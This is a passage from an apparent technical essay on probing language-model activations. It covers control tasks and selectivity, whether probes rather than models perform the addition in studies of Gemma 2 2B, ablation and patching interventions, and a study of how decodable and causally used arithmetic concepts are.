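This is a good argument if the goal is to measure information. But by their theorem, a perfect probe would reveal something about language and nothing about the model, since the sentence contains the same information. They accept this and recommend that researchers study how easy the information is to extract, which is again a reason to use simple probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring this ease by the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who has the activations. The message gets longer if the probe is more complicated or makes more mistakes.

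*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its method, which uses prompts to extract a property, scored 74.48% on a control task, 19.80 points below its score on the real task. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would have been the worst method in the study, although another test had shown the opposite. An activation that identifies the word contains all the information a control task requires, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe.

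Testing a probe on random labels also can't reveal whether it calculates the property itself. A probe that added two numbers would fail on random labels and succeed on real sums, so its selectivity would be high. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That conclusion doesn't follow when the property is easy to calculate from other readable properties.

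### Was the probe doing the addition?

Sun and colleagues used probes at the equals sign to read the hundreds digit of Gemma 2 2B's answers to addition problems. The model gets only about 1% of these problems wrong, almost always in the hundreds digit. In an ordinary sample, its answer would nearly always match the true answer, and a probe for one would pass as a probe for the other. The researchers therefore chose 800 sums with a balance of right and wrong answers.

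The types of probe that could read the model's answer also exceeded 90% accuracy in the late layers when the researchers trained them to read the true answer. Only the linear probe failed at both tasks. The researchers could also predict whether the model was wrong by checking whether a probe for its answer agreed with a probe for the true answer. The error detectors built in this and similar ways were mostly over 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

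It looks as though the model had the right digit even when it wrote a wrong one, but the probe might have done the sum. A logistic probe is capable of this. Suppose the activation holds the two numbers a and b along two directions, and the probe gives each digit k the score

k(a + b + 0.5)/100 − k(k + 1)/2

The score for k is higher than the score for k − 1 exactly when a + b is at least 100k, so the correct hundreds digit always scores highest. The probe therefore gets the right answer even though the model has not added the two numbers. For 327 + 471 = 798, for example, the digit 7 scores 27.895 and the digit 8 scores 27.880.

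To test for this, Sun and colleagues used their layer-5 probes for the digits of the two numbers, which were 88.33% to 100% accurate. They reasoned that if probes could add, they should predict the answer in any layer where they can read the two numbers. But the probes predicted the answer accurately only in much later layers.

The argument has some force. If the misread digits were random and independent, adding the digits read at layer 5 would give the right hundreds digit about 89% of the time. The answer probes did not do this at layer 5, so they had not learned to add from those activations. They could still have been adding at layer 20, if the layers in between had put the two numbers into a form that makes addition easy, such as values along a line. Learning to combine six digits from 560 training sums is also harder than reading each digit with a separate probe. The paper doesn't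 specify which token the layer-5 digit probes read. If it wasn't the equals sign, the answer probes may not have had access to the same digits.

The linear probe provides better evidence. If the activations encoded the two numbers linearly and precisely enough, a linear probe could also have found the hundreds digit by rounding (a + b + 0.5)/100 − 0.5, but it failed at every layer. This counts against the simplest way of adding, though a linear probe can also fail because it has too few training examples. Sun and colleagues cautiously interpret the probes as refining partial and noisy information about the result that is already in the activations.

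One of the paper's layer-5 probes scored perfectly, on the units digit of the second number. The paper doesn't state the size of this test, but if it used the 240 held-out sums, the probe for the tens digit missed only one. The units digit is also the token just before the equals sign. If the probe read the model's activations at the equals sign, its success shows only that the model had moved a digit forward by one token.

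### Does the model use what the probe reads?

On about half of these sums, the model wrote a wrong hundreds digit, though the probes could usually read the right one. Even if the right digit was in the activations, it did not determine what the model wrote. Belinkov describes a similar result from an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy. They trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so that it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

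Sun and colleagues also used an error detector to flag suspicious steps in word problems, then prompted the model to redo them. This corrected up to 11.8% of the 178 flagged errors. The result is useful, but it doesn't show that the model uses the digits, because the researchers changed the prompt and not the activations.

An intervention changes the activations along the probe's directions and leaves the rest alone. Let the columns of P be those directions, at right angles and of length 1. Two common interventions are

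- ablation: h → h − PPᵀ(h − h̄)
- patching: h → h + PPᵀ(h̃ − h)

where h̄ is the average activation and h̃ is the activation from another problem. Ablation removes what distinguishes this problem along the probe's directions, and patching inserts the other problem's values. If the output changes more than it does for random directions, it depends on the directions that the researcher changed.

The model may still use the information even if an intervention has no effect. The activation may contain two copies of a digit, and the probe may read the one that later layers don't use.

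A positive result can mislead too. Suppose the digit t lies along a direction u that later layers ignore, while they respond to a direction v that never varies on ordinary inputs. A probe along (u + v)/√2 reads the digit perfectly. Patching in the digit t̃ along this direction changes the activation by

(t̃ − t)(u + v)/2

This moves the activation along v, so the output changes even though the model never used the digit. Random directions are a poor safeguard because they rarely have a large component along v.

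The only evidence of this kind for the digit probes comes from Levy and Geva's edits to Llama, which produced exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases.

### Decodable almost everywhere

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested on the same activations whether a concept could be decoded and whether the model used it. They gave GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B additions and multiplications of numbers up to 99, and kept the problems that each model answered correctly. They then looked for 108 concepts, such as digits, carries and partial products, in the activations at the equals sign at five layers of each model. Of the 1,620 combinations of concept, layer and model, 1,445 (89%) were decodable.

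"Decodable" here means that the average activations for a concept's different values varied more along at least one direction than they did with shuffled labels. It doesn't refer to held-out accuracy. Of the 175 combinations not labeled decodable, 155 had too few problems to test and only 20 failed. Because 98.6% of the tested combinations passed, we learn little about any particular concept from a pass.

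Depending on the model and task, 78% to 91% of concept pairs also had subspaces (the sets of directions found for each concept) that were closer together than expected by chance. Some overlap is inevitable in arithmetic. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product 3 × 7 = 21 determines both the final 1 and the carried 2, so a probe for the final digit can succeed by reading the product. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model has a structure specific to the concept. The percentages may exaggerate the overlap, though, because the subspaces had a median of nine dimensions and a single shared direction was enough for a pair to count. Random subspaces in 4,096 dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so even a small overlap can exceed chance.

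Kumar and colleagues then fitted geometric shapes, such as helices, to the activations and tested whether the evidence for each shape grew or shrank after they removed the directions of related concepts. They called a shape "owned" by the concept if the evidence grew, and "inherited" otherwise. Only 253 of 1,330 shapes (19%) were owned. For some concepts, an "inherited" result was almost certain from the start. For example, the final digit of a product depends entirely on the product of the units digits, so removing the directions for the product of the units digits also removes those for the final digit.

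Ablating the probe's directions lowered the models' accuracy by 12.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 18.1 points in Pythia and 5.0 in Llama. For the main concepts, such as the digits of the answer, ablation at layer 4 changed average accuracy by no more than two points in any model.

Ablating a shape's directions clearly affected the output about as often for owned shapes (41%) as for inherited ones (42%). Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed every test, though the count depends on the thresholds and on which related concepts the researchers listed. The final digit of a product had an inherited shape in all 30 cases tested, yet ablating that shape had a clear average effect in two of the three models. With an intervention alone, the researchers might have attributed this effect to the final digit when it came from the product of the units digits.
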